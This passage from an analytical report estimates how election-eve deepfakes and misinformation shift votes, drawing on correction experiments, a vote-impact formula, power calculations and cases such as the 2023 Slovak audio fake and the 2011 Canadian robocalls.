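Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Corrections work best on belief in a claim, which a fact-check addresses directly. Judging guilt requires an inference, as does answering the question about the liquor store. Ratings of a politician depend on many other things, so both the damage and any echo may be too small to measure. If a fifth of the damage in the 2020 experiments remained after the fact-check, the echo would be about 0.15 points, too small to detect even with 17,629 participants. Those experiments therefore don't contradict Thorson's.

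The corrections also differed. A warning that a video is fake gives people no other account of what Carter did, whereas a fact-check usually presents evidence. According to Petrova's PsyPost article, the point-by-point fact-check in the American and Dutch experiments did not restore the ratings of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma, so this difference can't be the whole explanation.

The politician, Carter, was invented for the experiment, so participants knew almost nothing about him apart from the video. That makes him more like a little-known council candidate than a national leader. Some participants may also have treated the confession as part of a story they were supposed to judge, as filmgoers can find a character guilty while knowing the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out, although no participant's written answer suggested it.

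No single experiment varied all these factors, so nobody can say how much each contributes. A *k* of about one half seems reasonable for a bare label on a video of an obscure candidate. It is probably higher for a detailed fact-check about a well-known candidate, but the Pelosi and Buma results are a reason not to assume it is always close to one.

### How long a correction lasts

The remaining difference is delay. Horvath, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting campaign misinformation*, tested a real claim from the UK's 2017 general election, that EU migrants had put the National Health Service (NHS) under "unprecedented pressure". They surveyed 1,841 people during the campaign and again after the vote, on average 16 days later. Three groups read a fact-check comparing the cost of migration with larger costs such as new technology and rising wages, with each group shown a different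 source for it, either an independent fact-checker, the left-leaning *Guardian* or the right-leaning *Daily Telegraph*. A fourth group read none.

The survey asked everyone whether they believed the claim, so even the fourth group had read it, and that group resembles voters who see a claim but never receive a correction. Right after the fact-check, the other groups were between 0.19 and 0.30 points closer to the truth than the fourth group on a five-point scale. At the follow-up, the differences were between −0.02 and 0.06 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The fact-check had supplied an alternative explanation, as the mental-model theory recommends, but its effect didn't last, so failure to retrieve the correction is the more likely problem over a period of weeks.

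According to the errata, 48.9% of the effect on belief in the 2020 US experiments remained after about a week. After more than two weeks, the estimate was 34.3%, which was not distinguishable from zero. The original article had reported 66% and 50%.

Chae, Groeling and Song found a similar pattern in two experiments with 6,983 people, reported in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026). The first used PolitiFact's checks of claims about real politicians, including Adam Schiff and Nikki Haley, and questioned participants immediately and two weeks later. The second used misleading claims that Kamala Harris wanted to defund the police and that Donald Trump planned to cut Medicare. It also randomised the time between the fact-check and the later questions, so the researchers could trace the fading more closely. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons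 learned*, the benefit of the fact-checks weakened after five to seven days and had largely gone within two weeks.

The benefit lasted up to two weeks for participants who were reminded to think about whether the claims were accurate. The reminders did not repeat the fact-check, so these participants must still have had it in memory. *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), the research group's summary, suggests that a correction stops being "top of mind" rather than being forgotten.

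Chae and colleagues found no durable belief echoes. This need not conflict with Thorson's results, because an echo that lasts until an election two days later and disappears within two weeks would fit both.

Corrections fade, which is a problem when a false claim circulates for months but matters less in the last days of a campaign. Suppose a fake does four points of damage with a half-life of four days, and a correction repairs three of those points with a half-life of two days. At first *k* is 75%. After two days, 2.8 points of damage would remain without the correction, which still repairs 1.5 of them, so *k* is 53%. After eight days, *k* is 19%.

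The real numbers may be better than that. In the 2020 experiments, the fact-checks' effect on beliefs had a half-life of about a week, while the damage to Pelosi's and Buma's ratings seems to have had a half-life below four days. But effects on beliefs and ratings need not fade at the same rate.

### Before, during or after

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) compared identical corrections shown at different moments. Across two experiments, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and some just after rating it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags.

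Tags shown afterwards reduced mistakes by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown alongside. Tags shown beforehand increased mistakes by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the other. Brashier and colleagues take this as evidence for the retrieval explanation. If people mainly struggled to give up beliefs they had already formed, tags shown first should have worked best, because people would have had no belief to give up.

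Those percentages combine true and false headlines, and much of the advantage of tagging afterwards came from the true ones. For false headlines alone, tags shown alongside or afterwards reduced belief slightly, by 0.08 and 0.12 points on a four-point scale, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Tags shown beforehand had no clear effect.

This doesn't show that a campaign should wait before it denies a fake. In these experiments, the correction came seconds after participants judged the headline and told them whether they were right. A denial 12 hours later gives no such feedback, and some people will have voted by then. The experiments are also little evidence for or against the mental-model explanation, because a headline with a tag doesn't involve a sequence of events with a gap in it. Forgetting can't explain why Clark and Lewandowsky's participants relied on Carter's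 confession minutes after reading the warning. Both explanations are probably right, over different lengths of time.

### How many viewers a correction reaches

In all of these experiments, the researchers showed participants the correction. Outside a survey, most people who see a false claim probably never see the fact-check. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler combined a survey with records of the websites people visited during the 2016 US campaign, and found that fact-checks almost never reached the readers of the articles they debunked.

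Fact-checks also had few readers in 2020. Coppock and colleagues chose fact-checks that were popular on PolitiFact's website. Those about claims that appealed to Republicans averaged 138,971 page views over eight weeks, and those about claims that appealed to Democrats averaged 45,123. About 158 million Americans voted that year, so even the higher average is less than one view per thousand voters. A fact-check of an election-eve fake would have two days to accumulate views instead of eight weeks.

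Page views leave out people who saw a warning label on Facebook, heard a denial on the radio or learned from a friend that the video was fake. A candidate's denial on the evening news can reach millions, so *c* could be far higher for a famous fake than for an ordinary one, and web traffic alone is not enough to estimate it. A survey could measure *c* by asking people who saw the fake whether and when they heard it was false.

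A correction's reach usually limits its benefit more than its quality does. A perfect correction that reaches 10% of viewers removes 10% of the total damage, while one that repairs half the damage to each viewer it reaches removes 30% if it reaches 60% of them.

### Removal without notice

Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that warnings are not enough and that regulators should therefore consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes. Removal protects people who have not yet seen the fake, but it does nothing for those who have unless someone tells them why it disappeared. A viewer who goes back and finds the video gone might conclude that it was fake, or that someone powerful wanted to hide it.

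Suppose one million voters would see a fake before the polls closed if it stayed up, and 600,000 have already seen it when the platform acts. Suppose also that a label or notice repairs 60% of the damage for each person who sees it. The table expresses the total damage as the number of uncorrected viewers who would account for it.

| Platform's response | Equivalent number of uncorrected viewers |
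|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 |
| Label the post | 760,000 |
| Remove it without notice | 600,000 |
| Remove it and notify half of those who saw it | 420,000 |

Labeling is the least effective of the three responses because new viewers still suffer 40% of the damage, and earlier viewers have little reason to return to the post and see the label. Removal with a notice is the most effective. The notice adds less when the platform acts earlier, because fewer people have seen the fake.

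Platforms have the logs they would need to notify people who saw a fake. In April 2020 Facebook announced that it would show messages to people who had liked, reacted to or commented on harmful false claims about COVID-19 that it had since removed, directing them to a World Health Organization page that debunked myths about the virus. The plan left out people who had only watched or read the posts, who are usually the great majority. A notice about a political fake would have to reach them too, and before they voted.

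### Can a late rebuttal spread the claim?

A rebuttal also reaches people who never saw the fake. If they come away with a slightly worse opinion of the candidate, the rebuttal does some damage of its own. Whether it helps overall depends on the audience:

**a rebuttal helps if R × k > M × r**

*R* is the number of earlier viewers the rebuttal reaches, *M* is the number of people who first hear of the claim from the rebuttal, and *r* is the damage to each newcomer as a share of the damage to someone who sees the fake without a correction.

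Suppose 200,000 voters saw a fake, and an evening news programme then corrects it for an audience of five million that includes all of them. With *k* at 60%, the correction repairs the equivalent of the full damage to 120,000 people. The other 4.8 million viewers are newcomers, so the programme does more harm than good if *r* exceeds just 2.5%. If the newcomers reacted like people who saw the fake and then its correction, *r* would be 40%, and the broadcast would do 16 times as much damage as it repaired.

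In practice *r* should be well below 40%, because newcomers can hear the claim and its refutation together without watching the fake. Dan's text-only fakes did no substantial damage even without a correction, which suggests that a programme should describe the video instead of playing it. In the 2020 experiments, people who saw both a claim and its fact-check rated the target about the same as people who saw neither. None of the fact-checks made participants believe the claims more, which is an old worry about corrections that repeat the false claim. According to Brashier and colleagues, it is best to restate a false claim when correcting it.

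But none of this establishes that *r* is below 2.5%. Testing that would take a very large sample and a group that sees only the rebuttal. Until someone runs that test, it makes sense to match the rebuttal to the fake's audience. If most voters have already seen the fake, a rebuttal can harm few newcomers. If a few thousand people saw it in one town's Facebook groups, a reply in those groups is safer than a national news conference.

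### Warnings when no rebuttal can arrive in time

Sometimes a rebuttal can't reach voters before they vote. The fake may appear too late, or the country may have an *election silence*, a legal ban on campaigning just before and during voting, as Slovakia and Argentina do. The alternative is to warn voters in advance.

General advice about deepfakes does not seem to help people identify them. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, describes a British study in which participants tried to pick out the one deepfake among five videos. Only 21.6% succeeded, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The tips on spotting false news in the Pelosi and Buma experiments also had almost no effect.

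A general warning can reduce a fake's influence. In their second experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky told some participants only to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". They were no more likely than unwarned viewers to think the Carter video was fake, but they rated his guilt at 0.73 on average, almost as low as viewers who got the specific warning.

The general warning also weakened the effect of a genuine video of the same confession, from 2.18 to 1.49. This drop was smaller than the 1.41 points for the deepfake, but the groups had about 40 people each, and the difference between the two drops could be chance. Even if the difference is real, the warning could reduce the influence of genuine clips more in total, because voters see far more of them. If they see 19 genuine clips for every fake, the total reduction is about nine times as large for the genuine clips. Clark and Lewandowsky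 recommend against general warnings for this reason, and earlier experiments by Ternovski and colleagues, in which such warnings made people doubt real political videos, support them.

A campaign that learns of a fake before it spreads could issue a specific warning instead. The experiments suggest this might remove half or more of the effect, at least when voters read the warning immediately before the video. Spearing and colleagues showed the warning by itself on the screen for at least five seconds, so it got far more attention than most labels do. A warning issued a week early would probably do less, since the tags that Brashier and colleagues showed before false headlines had no clear effect a week later.

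Specific warnings can also be abused. A candidate who expects a damaging but genuine recording to come out can announce that a deepfake is coming. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely told participants that the genuine Carter video was a deepfake, the share who judged him guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%.

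## Estimating the effect on votes without a comparison election

Researchers can estimate how many votes a fake affected by putting numbers into the vote formula, or they can look in the polls, the count or the turnout records for a change that the fake might explain.

### Building the estimate from its parts

In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) applied the multiplication method to vaccine-related links on Facebook. They predicted each link's effect by combining experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourcing and machine learning.

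Misinformation that fact-checkers had flagged did more damage per view than unflagged vaccine-sceptical content, but few people saw it. According to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, more than 50 million users viewed one Chicago Tribune article about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination. That was over six times the views of all flagged content combined.

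Allen and her co-authors also estimated that as many as three million more Americans might have been vaccinated without the sceptical content. They call that analysis exploratory because it depends on a further assumption about how many people act on their intentions, as an estimate of votes would.

For a single fake, researchers can test the item itself instead of predicting its effect. Here is the vote formula with purely illustrative numbers:

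**200,000 × (1 − 0.2) × 0.02 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 2,128 votes**

Of the 200,000 voters who see the fake, 40,000 have already voted. The fake lowers the other 160,000 voters' probability of voting for the target by two percentage points, so the target would lose 3,200 votes if they all voted immediately. By the time they vote, 70% of the effect is left, which reduces the loss to 2,240 votes. A correction reaches a tenth of these voters and removes half of the remaining effect on them, which reduces the loss by 112 votes. If three million people vote, the final loss of 2,128 votes is 0.07% of the total.

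### Discounting effects measured in surveys

A survey experiment could plausibly find an effect of two percentage points, but persuasion usually looks weaker in real campaigns. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) analysed 40 existing field experiments and nine new ones in which campaigns tried to persuade American voters by post, by phone, through advertisements or on the doorstep. Among the existing studies, contact within two months of a general election raised support by an average of 0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that such contact persuades one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175.

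These are effects at or near election day, so they already include some fading and should replace *a* × *d* in the formula, not *a* alone. Using a rate of one in 800 reduces the worked estimate from 2,128 votes to 190, and using one in 175 reduces it to about 870.

A fabricated scandal may well persuade more people than a leaflet does. Kalla and Broockman think the effects are tiny because, late in a campaign, voters have already heard what the campaigns have to tell them, and most follow their party. Voters would not have heard a newly invented scandal before. Their analysis also leaves out the effects of news coverage and of revelations about candidates. Party loyalty would still limit the damage.

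The discount should be smaller when the ballot has no party labels. In votes on ballot measures, campaign contact moved 3.2% of voters on average (interval 1.4 to 5.0). Kalla and Broockman also report clear effects in primaries, but their average of 4.5 points has an interval from −1.4 to 10.4, so the evidence for primaries is weaker than their summary suggests.

Their discount comes from studying which candidate voters chose, so it doesn't apply to fakes that keep people from voting. *Does Misinformation Demobilize the Electorate?* (Cornwall and Kessler, 2012) describes an experiment in which Barton held a mock election for governor on a university campus. False information about when to vote halved turnout, but a warning beforehand removed the effect.

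#### How large the discount should be

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026, compares persuasion inside and outside a survey. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot for everyday use. For some, the chatbot argued against their position on universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had one openly persuasive conversation as part of a survey. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single conversation moved it by 0.36.

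Dividing *a* by ten because of this result would count some of the difference twice, since other terms in the formula already account for it. Four in ten people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, and *N* already excludes people who never see a fake. Among those the argument did reach, the estimated effect was 0.068. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to fading, which *d* covers. The estimate was 0.14 among people who'd had an opening for such a conversation in the 24 hours before the final survey, but that comparison is shaky because they were not a random group.

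If it is roughly right, *a* should be divided by about 2.6 instead of ten, which gives 830 votes. This factor may not apply to fakes, though. The chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income in each covert conversation and 212 in each open one, whereas a video is the same length in a feed as in a survey. On the other hand, the researchers chose basic income because they expected opinions about it to be easy to change, and opinions about a party leader are hard to change the day before an election.

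### Which uncertainty matters most

Each row of this table changes one input and leaves the others unchanged. The low value for *a* is close to what Kalla and Broockman's best guess implies before fading. The values for *d* correspond to two days of fading with a one-day half-life and one day of fading with a four-day half-life.

| Input | Values tried | Votes moved | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
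| *a*, immediate effect | 0.2 to 3 points | 210 to 3,190 | 15 |
| *N*, voters exposed | 100,000 to 400,000 | 1,060 to 4,260 | 4 |
| *d*, share left | 25% to 84% | 760 to 2,550 | 3.4 |
| *b*, already voted | 50% to 10% | 1,330 to 2,390 | 1.8 |
| *c*, reached by correction | 60% to 0% | 1,570 to 2,240 | 1.4 |
| *k*, share repaired | 100% to 20% | 2,020 to 2,200 | 1.1 |

If the errors are independent, they combine into a range in which the highest estimate is about 28 times the lowest. Because the inputs multiply, this calculation adds the squares of their logarithms. Knowing *N* exactly would reduce the ratio to 21, and knowing *a* exactly would reduce it to seven. Better data from platforms would therefore narrow the range only modestly, unless it also helped researchers measure the effect on each viewer.

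*k* ranks low because few people in the example hear the correction. If 80% heard it, raising *k* from 20% to 100% would cut the loss from about 1,880 votes to about 450.

The effect on the margin depends on what the lost voters do instead. Suppose the target would have won by 3,000 votes. If all 2,128 lost voters stay at home, the target still wins by 872. If they all switch to the main rival, the rival gains 2,128 as well and wins by 1,256. In general:

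**change in margin = votes lost × (1 + s)**

Here *s* is the share of lost voters who switch to the main rival. If half of them do, the target loses by 192.

### Comparing polls with the result

Working backwards from an election result avoids estimating *a* in a survey. The simplest version compares the final polls with the vote count and attributes the gap to the fake. This assumes that the polls would have matched the count if the fake had not appeared.

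WGBH's *Pollsters find at best mixed evidence Comey letter swayed election* (2017) reports that US state polls missed by an average of 5 points in 2016. That error is at least 35 times as large as the change in the worked example, which is 0.07 to 0.14 points on the margin. Voters also decide late for ordinary reasons. Kennedy and colleagues estimate that about 13% of Wisconsin voters decided in the final week, and that those voters favoured Trump by nearly 30 points. If they had split evenly, the margin would have differed by about four points.

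Comparing polls from before and after an event should work better, because errors that affect both sets cancel out. Analysts who tried this with the Comey letter of October 2016 still disagree about its effect.

In *The Comey effect*, Wang (2016) found a swing of four points towards Trump, about half of which lasted. Kennedy and colleagues used all the national polls since 1 September and estimated an immediate drop of about two points for Clinton, which did not last. In *Clinton's Comey claim doesn't add up* (2017), an article in the Prince George Citizen, political scientists Panagopoulos and Weinschenk reported a small drop that was not statistically significant.

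Much of this disagreement is about dates. A poll takes several days, so analysts must choose which day it describes. Kennedy and colleagues plotted tracking polls by release date and saw Clinton's lead begin to fall on 24 or 25 October. Since the interviews came earlier, they reason that the slide may have begun on the 22nd or 23rd, well before the letter of the 28th. Wang assigned each poll to every day it covered, which makes a sudden change appear too early. In his first version the drop came before the letter, so he moved the whole series three days later, which he admits is "a bit of a kludge". Both corrections are reasonable, but they move the start of the slide in opposite directions, and each is about as large as the gap in dispute.

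The null result is not very reassuring either. Panagopoulos and Weinschenk had only 130 daily observations, which they acknowledge makes effects hard to detect. With the same method, they also found no effect from the *Access Hollywood* recording, in which Trump boasted about his sexual exploits, although Kennedy and colleagues thought it had noticeably affected the race. Wang complained that anyone can cast doubt on an obvious effect by choosing a method with large error bars.

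Whether the effect lasted matters because Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by a combined 77,744 votes, or 0.56%. If those states moved like the country, a lasting two-point effect would have been enough to decide them, but a temporary one might not have been.

A single survey that is already under way when the fake appears avoids some of these problems. Researchers compare the people interviewed before it with those interviewed afterwards, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. But people who are easy to reach tend to answer first, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Researchers also have little time to interview the second group. With 1,000 interviews before the fake and 300 after it, the margin of error on the difference is about 6.4 points.

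### Comparing early and election-day votes

People who voted before the fake appeared can't have been influenced by it. Where officials count early votes separately, researchers can compare the gap between early and election-day voters with the same gap at the previous election. If the target did unusually badly on election day, the fake is a possible reason.

For this to work, the same kinds of people must vote early in each election. Suppose one million people usually vote on election day and split evenly, but this year 10,000 of the target's supporters vote early instead. The target's election-day share falls by half a point even though nobody has changed their mind. That drop is several times the effect in the worked example. Kennedy and colleagues recall that journalists read the early voting in Florida and North Carolina in 2016 as good news for Clinton, who lost both states.

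Anything else that happens in the last two days also affects only the later voters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a fake from that of a final debate or a real scandal.

### Comparing places with more and less exposure

If a fake reaches some places more than others, researchers can compare how voting changed in each. In *Does fake news affect voting behaviour?*, Cantarella, Fraccaroli and Volpe (2023) did this for Trentino-Alto Adige/Südtirol, a region of northern Italy where most people speak Italian in some municipalities and German in others. Fake news about the 2018 Italian election circulated in Italian. The researchers counted each municipality's likes for Facebook pages that spread fake news, then compared its votes in 2013 and 2018.

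People who like such pages may have supported populist parties anyway. To separate out this prior support, the researchers predicted each municipality's likes from its Italian-speaking population in 1971, which the campaign could not have influenced, and used only the predicted likes in their estimate. They estimate that populist parties gained 0.145 votes per additional like. They weighted the votes by how populist each party was, measured by the number of exclamation marks in its Facebook posts. Most of the growth in the populist vote had other causes.

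The method assumes that language affected votes only through exposure to fake news. But Italian speakers probably also saw more of the populist parties' genuine campaigning and more Italian television. If either won votes, the method attributes them to fake news. Cantarella and colleagues accept that they can't test the assumption. The usual check is whether the two groups' votes moved in parallel across earlier elections, but the populist Five Star Movement didn't exist at the previous one, in 2008.

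Cantarella and colleagues also changed their answer as they revised the analysis. In the first version, from June 2019, they reported a "negligible and non-significant effect". In a 2020 version, they found that fake news and populist voting were correlated, but that less than half of the correlation was causal.

The effect of an election-eve fake is harder to estimate. The Italian pages had months to collect likes, but a video that is online for 12 hours leaves no public record of where its viewers live. If it spreads nationally, there may be no unexposed places to compare with.

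#### The Canadian robocalls

Deceptive phone calls are easier to locate geographically. During Canada's 2011 federal election, opposition supporters reported automated calls that falsely told them their polling station had moved. Cornwall and Kessler examined 27 ridings (electoral districts) where the media had reported such calls.

Turnout was higher in the ridings with reported calls (53.3%) than elsewhere (52.1%). But the calls seem to have targeted close races, which attract more voters anyway, so the higher turnout doesn't show that the calls were harmless. Cornwall and Kessler therefore compared polling stations within each riding. Between 2008 and 2011, turnout fell in areas that favoured the opposition relative to areas that favoured the Conservatives, and this relative drop was larger in the ridings with reported calls. They estimate that the calls reduced turnout by three points,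 or about 2,500 voters per riding, with a lower bound of 1,000.

Cornwall and Kessler used a list of affected ridings from 26 February 2012. As the story spread, more people came forward and the list grew to 77 ridings. With the longer lists, the estimated effect is much smaller and no longer statistically significant. Cornwall and Kessler consider the later reports less reliable, and adding unaffected ridings would dilute a real effect. But the estimate would also shrink if the first result had been partly luck.

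We can use the formula to roughly check the estimate of 2,500 lost votes per riding. In a poll, about 4% of Canadians, or a million people, strongly agreed that they had received a call meant to confuse them about where to vote. If they all lived in the 27 ridings, there were about 37,000 of them per riding, and 7% would have had to stay home to produce the estimated loss. If they were spread over all 308 ridings, there were about 3,200 per riding, and more than three quarters would have had to stay home. The estimate is believable only if the calls were heavily concentrated in the 27 ridings.

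Investigators who obtain the list of numbers called can get a better estimate by matching the numbers to US states' records of who voted, then comparing turnout with that of similar people who got no call. This assumes that, after accounting for past voting, the caller's choice of numbers was unrelated to who was going to vote. If the caller chose people who looked likely to stay at home, the call will seem more effective than it was. The records also don't show whom anyone voted for.

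### How small an effect a study can detect

Even a perfect comparison needs enough people. Suppose researchers compare two equal groups, support is near 50%, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *δ* at the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs:

**n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ δ² = 3.92 ÷ δ²**

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split.

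Detecting a two-point difference takes 9,800 people per group, which is close to the number of calls in New Hampshire. Detecting a difference of 0.07 points takes about eight million per group, which is more than the three million voters in the election. Few studies are nearly that large. An experiment on digital advertising and turnout by Minali Aggarwal, Jennifer Allen and colleagues cost $8.9 million and covered two million people. A sample of that size, split into two equal groups, could detect a difference of about 0.2 points.

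The eight million figure is so high because the effect is averaged over the whole electorate, including 2.8 million people who never saw the fake. Among the 160,000 who saw it and had not yet voted, the effect in the worked example is 1.33 points, which a study could detect with about 22,000 people per group. Records of who saw a fake therefore help a study more than almost any increase in sample size, as long as the unexposed group is otherwise similar.

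#### "No effect detected"

Researchers whose study can't detect an effect will usually report that they found none. In the covert persuasion experiment, the researchers also treated one survey question as a hypothetical ballot. Covert persuasion moved support by one point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, which was not statistically significant. The same participants did show a small effect on a finer scale that combined three questions. The yes-or-no result can rule out an effect of five points but not one of two or three, which could matter in a close race. Researchers who find no significant effect should report the largest effect their data can't rule out.

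Small studies can also overestimate effects. With 9,800 people per group, an estimate must be at least about 1.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.07 points, any significant estimate in the right direction will be at least 20 times the true effect.

#### Close results

If the target of a fake loses by 500 votes, the fake needed to move only a few hundred votes to decide the election, but the close result is not evidence that it moved any. The weather, a local advertising campaign or a broken voting machine could also have changed the outcome.

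A small shift in votes is unlikely to decide an election unless observers already expect a close race. Suppose the target's lead without the fake is equally likely to be anywhere between minus ten and plus ten points. With three million voters, that range covers 600,000 votes. If all 2,128 lost voters switch to the opponent, the margin moves by 4,256 votes, so the fake changes the winner in about one in 140 elections. If observers know that the lead is within two points either way, the fake changes the winner in about one in 28. People who make fakes can use polls to choose close races, so the second figure may be more relevant.

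### Designs to prepare before the campaign

Most of these problems come from starting the study after the fake has gone. Researchers could recruit a *standing panel* months earlier, record how its members plan to vote, and question them again after a fake appears and after the election. Knowing people's earlier intentions removes much of the noise from the estimate. When the Pew Research Center called 1,254 voters back after the 2016 election, 89% reported voting as they had said they would.

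A panel still needs to be very large. If one voter in 15 sees the fake, as in the worked example, a panel of 10,000 contains about 670 viewers. Even if earlier intentions have a correlation of 0.8 with votes, the smallest effect on viewers that this panel could reliably detect is about 3.4 points. Detecting an effect of 1.33 points would take about 64,000 members. Recruiting that many people is hard. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million registered voters by email, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Those who joined were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general.

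Panel members who saw the fake are not a random group either. Researchers can adjust for how these viewers planned to vote, but not for everything that made them more likely to see it.

Researchers can also write a rapid survey in advance, leaving a blank for the description of the fake, and register the sample size and analysis before anyone knows the results. Registration would prevent them from choosing between several defensible analyses afterwards, a serious risk given how much the Canadian, Italian and Comey estimates depended on such choices. The covert persuasion team registered its analysis before collecting outcome data and listed six departures from the plan. One was cancelling a second survey, due four weeks later, because the effect was already so small. This saved money, but nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

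#### Randomising the correction

Researchers can't ethically show a fake to randomly chosen voters just before a real election to test whether it works. According to Cornwall and Kessler, legal and ethical concerns had kept researchers from running any field experiment that deliberately misled voters, which is why Barton used a mock election. Randomising the correction is easier to defend. If a platform can't send a correction to all viewers of the fake at once, it can choose the order by lottery, and researchers can compare viewers who received the correction before voting with those who hadn't yet received it.

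This comparison measures only the damage that the notice repairs. If the notice raises support for the target by 0.7 points and other experiments suggest that it repairs half the damage, the fake lowered support by about 1.4 points. With 80,000 viewers in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.7-point repair if they knew how everyone voted. Because the ballot is secret, they would have to survey people instead. For a fake that affects turnout, researchers in some countries could use public records of who voted.

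The platform must not delay the notices for the sake of the experiment. A lottery is fair only when a delay is unavoidable, and it should not depend on voters' politics.

#### Holdout groups

Platforms could learn more from a *holdout group*, a random set of users who don't receive a particular feature. Before the campaign, a platform might stop recommending political videos from new accounts to 10% of its users. If one of those videos turned out to be fake, the platform could identify the holdout users who would otherwise have seen it and compare them with the people who did. In the worked example, this would give 16,000 holdout voters and 144,000 exposed ones who had not yet voted. If researchers knew how all of them voted, they could detect a difference of about 1.2 points.

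The holdout would have to begin before anyone knew about the fake. Once staff know that a video is fake, leaving it up to preserve the comparison would mean deceiving voters for research. They can act on the video immediately and still analyse what happened before they did. A holdout also hides genuine videos, including those of new candidates, from some users, so it should be small and last only as long as necessary.

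Consent is harder to settle. Participants in the covert persuasion experiment agreed to take part and knew they might encounter persuasive material. They used the chatbot in a study that ethics boards at two universities had reviewed. Ordinary users of a platform haven't agreed to anything so specific. Asking them first would be more respectful, but it could make them more suspicious of what they see and make the sample less representative.

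Even a survey can do some harm, because asking about a fake the day before a vote introduces it to people who had never heard of it. A survey of 2,000 people would affect few votes in a national election, but could matter in a village election. As soon as participants have answered, researchers should tell them that the item is false.

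## What the election-eve cases show

Between 2023 and 2025, four fakes became well known after they reached voters in the last few days before an election. The table compares them.

| | Slovakia, September 2023 | New Hampshire, January 2024 | Buenos Aires, May 2025 | Ireland, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it seemed to show | Candidate discussing vote-rigging | President Biden telling Democrats to skip the primary | Party leader withdrawing a candidate | News bulletin reporting a candidate's withdrawal |
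| Time before polls opened | 43 hours | About 36 hours | The night before | Two to three days |
| Known reach | About 143,000 views | 9,581 calls | Uncertain | 30,000 views or 30,000 shares |
| First denial | Within four hours | Next morning | Same night | Within a day |
| Removal | Blocked on some platforms, left up on Telegram | Not possible | Ordered within two hours | After several hours |
| Target's result | Second | Won | Third | Won |
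| Biggest gap in the data | Who heard it | Who stayed at home | Who saw and believed it | How many people saw it |

### How the Slovak recording spread

The Slovak recording lasted two minutes and 13 seconds and played over still photographs of Michal Šimečka and Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper Denník N. In it, the two seemed to discuss buying votes in Roma settlements. The sound was poor enough to need subtitles.

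IPI, a press freedom organisation, reconstructed how the file spread on Thursday 28 September. Someone created it at 10:04. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwarded it to his public Telegram channel at 12:05, and Peter Marček, a former MP, posted it on Facebook at 15:05. By about 16:00 it was also on TikTok and in chain emails.

Denník N called the recording a hoax at 15:58, less than an hour after Marček's post. The police warned about manipulated recordings at 16:41, and the news agency AFP published a detailed fact-check at 21:51. Polls opened on Saturday morning, so voters had about 39 hours to learn that the recording was fake, but nobody measured how many did.

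According to Kőváry Sólymos, the recording had over 13,000 views on Harabin's channel, more than 100,000 on Facebook and another 30,000 on Instagram. That totals about 143,000 views, or 3% of registered voters even if every view came from a different voter. But these figures leave out emails and private messages. Tomáš Krissak, who tracks disinformation at the Slovak company Gerulata Technologies, told The Times that hundreds of thousands of people had heard the recording (*Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?*, 2023). If so, most of them heard it somewhere not included in these counts.

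CrowdTangle found only 20 relevant Facebook posts because it didn't cover the unverified personal profiles where most of the sharing happened.

The state election commission's *Zápisnica o výsledku volieb do Národnej rady Slovenskej republiky* (2023) records 3,007,123 voters, of whom 58,333 voted by post. In the vote formula, *b*, the share who had already voted, was therefore at most about 2%, so almost everyone who heard the recording could still change their mind.

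### Election silence in practice

The recording appeared just after Slovakia's 48-hour election silence began. The Dial reports that the law stopped the media and the government from making specific statements about it. The police warned about AI-generated recordings in general, without naming Šimečka.

Denník N and AFP both published rebuttals during the election silence, and Šimečka called the recording a "colossal, blatant stupidity". Harabin and Marček shared the fake despite the silence. In practice, the law restrained the people spreading the recording less than it restrained broadcasters and officials, who could have reached the most people with a correction.

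The silence may also have limited the damage, since a rebuttal on television would have introduced the accusation to many people who had never heard it. Whether the silence helped or hurt Šimečka depends on how many voters had already heard the recording, which is unknown.

The silence also made the effect harder to measure. Pollsters had to publish their last surveys on Wednesday, the day before the recording came out, so no published polls cover the 48 hours in which the recording could have changed anyone's vote.

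### Did the recording swing the Slovak election?

Only one of the last three polls showed Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia (PS), in front, according to bne IntelliNews' *Progressive Slovakia looks best placed to form coalition in final opinion polls* (2023). The other two showed Robert Fico's party, Smer, narrowly ahead. Most accounts, however, start from the claim that Šimečka was ahead and then lost.

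| | NMS poll | Focus poll | Ipsos poll | Focus exit poll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smer | 19.4% | 18.0% | 20.6% | 21.9% | 22.9% |
| PS | 19.7% | 16.6% | 19.8% | 23.5% | 18.0% |
| Republika (far right) | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.6% | Above 5% | 4.75% |

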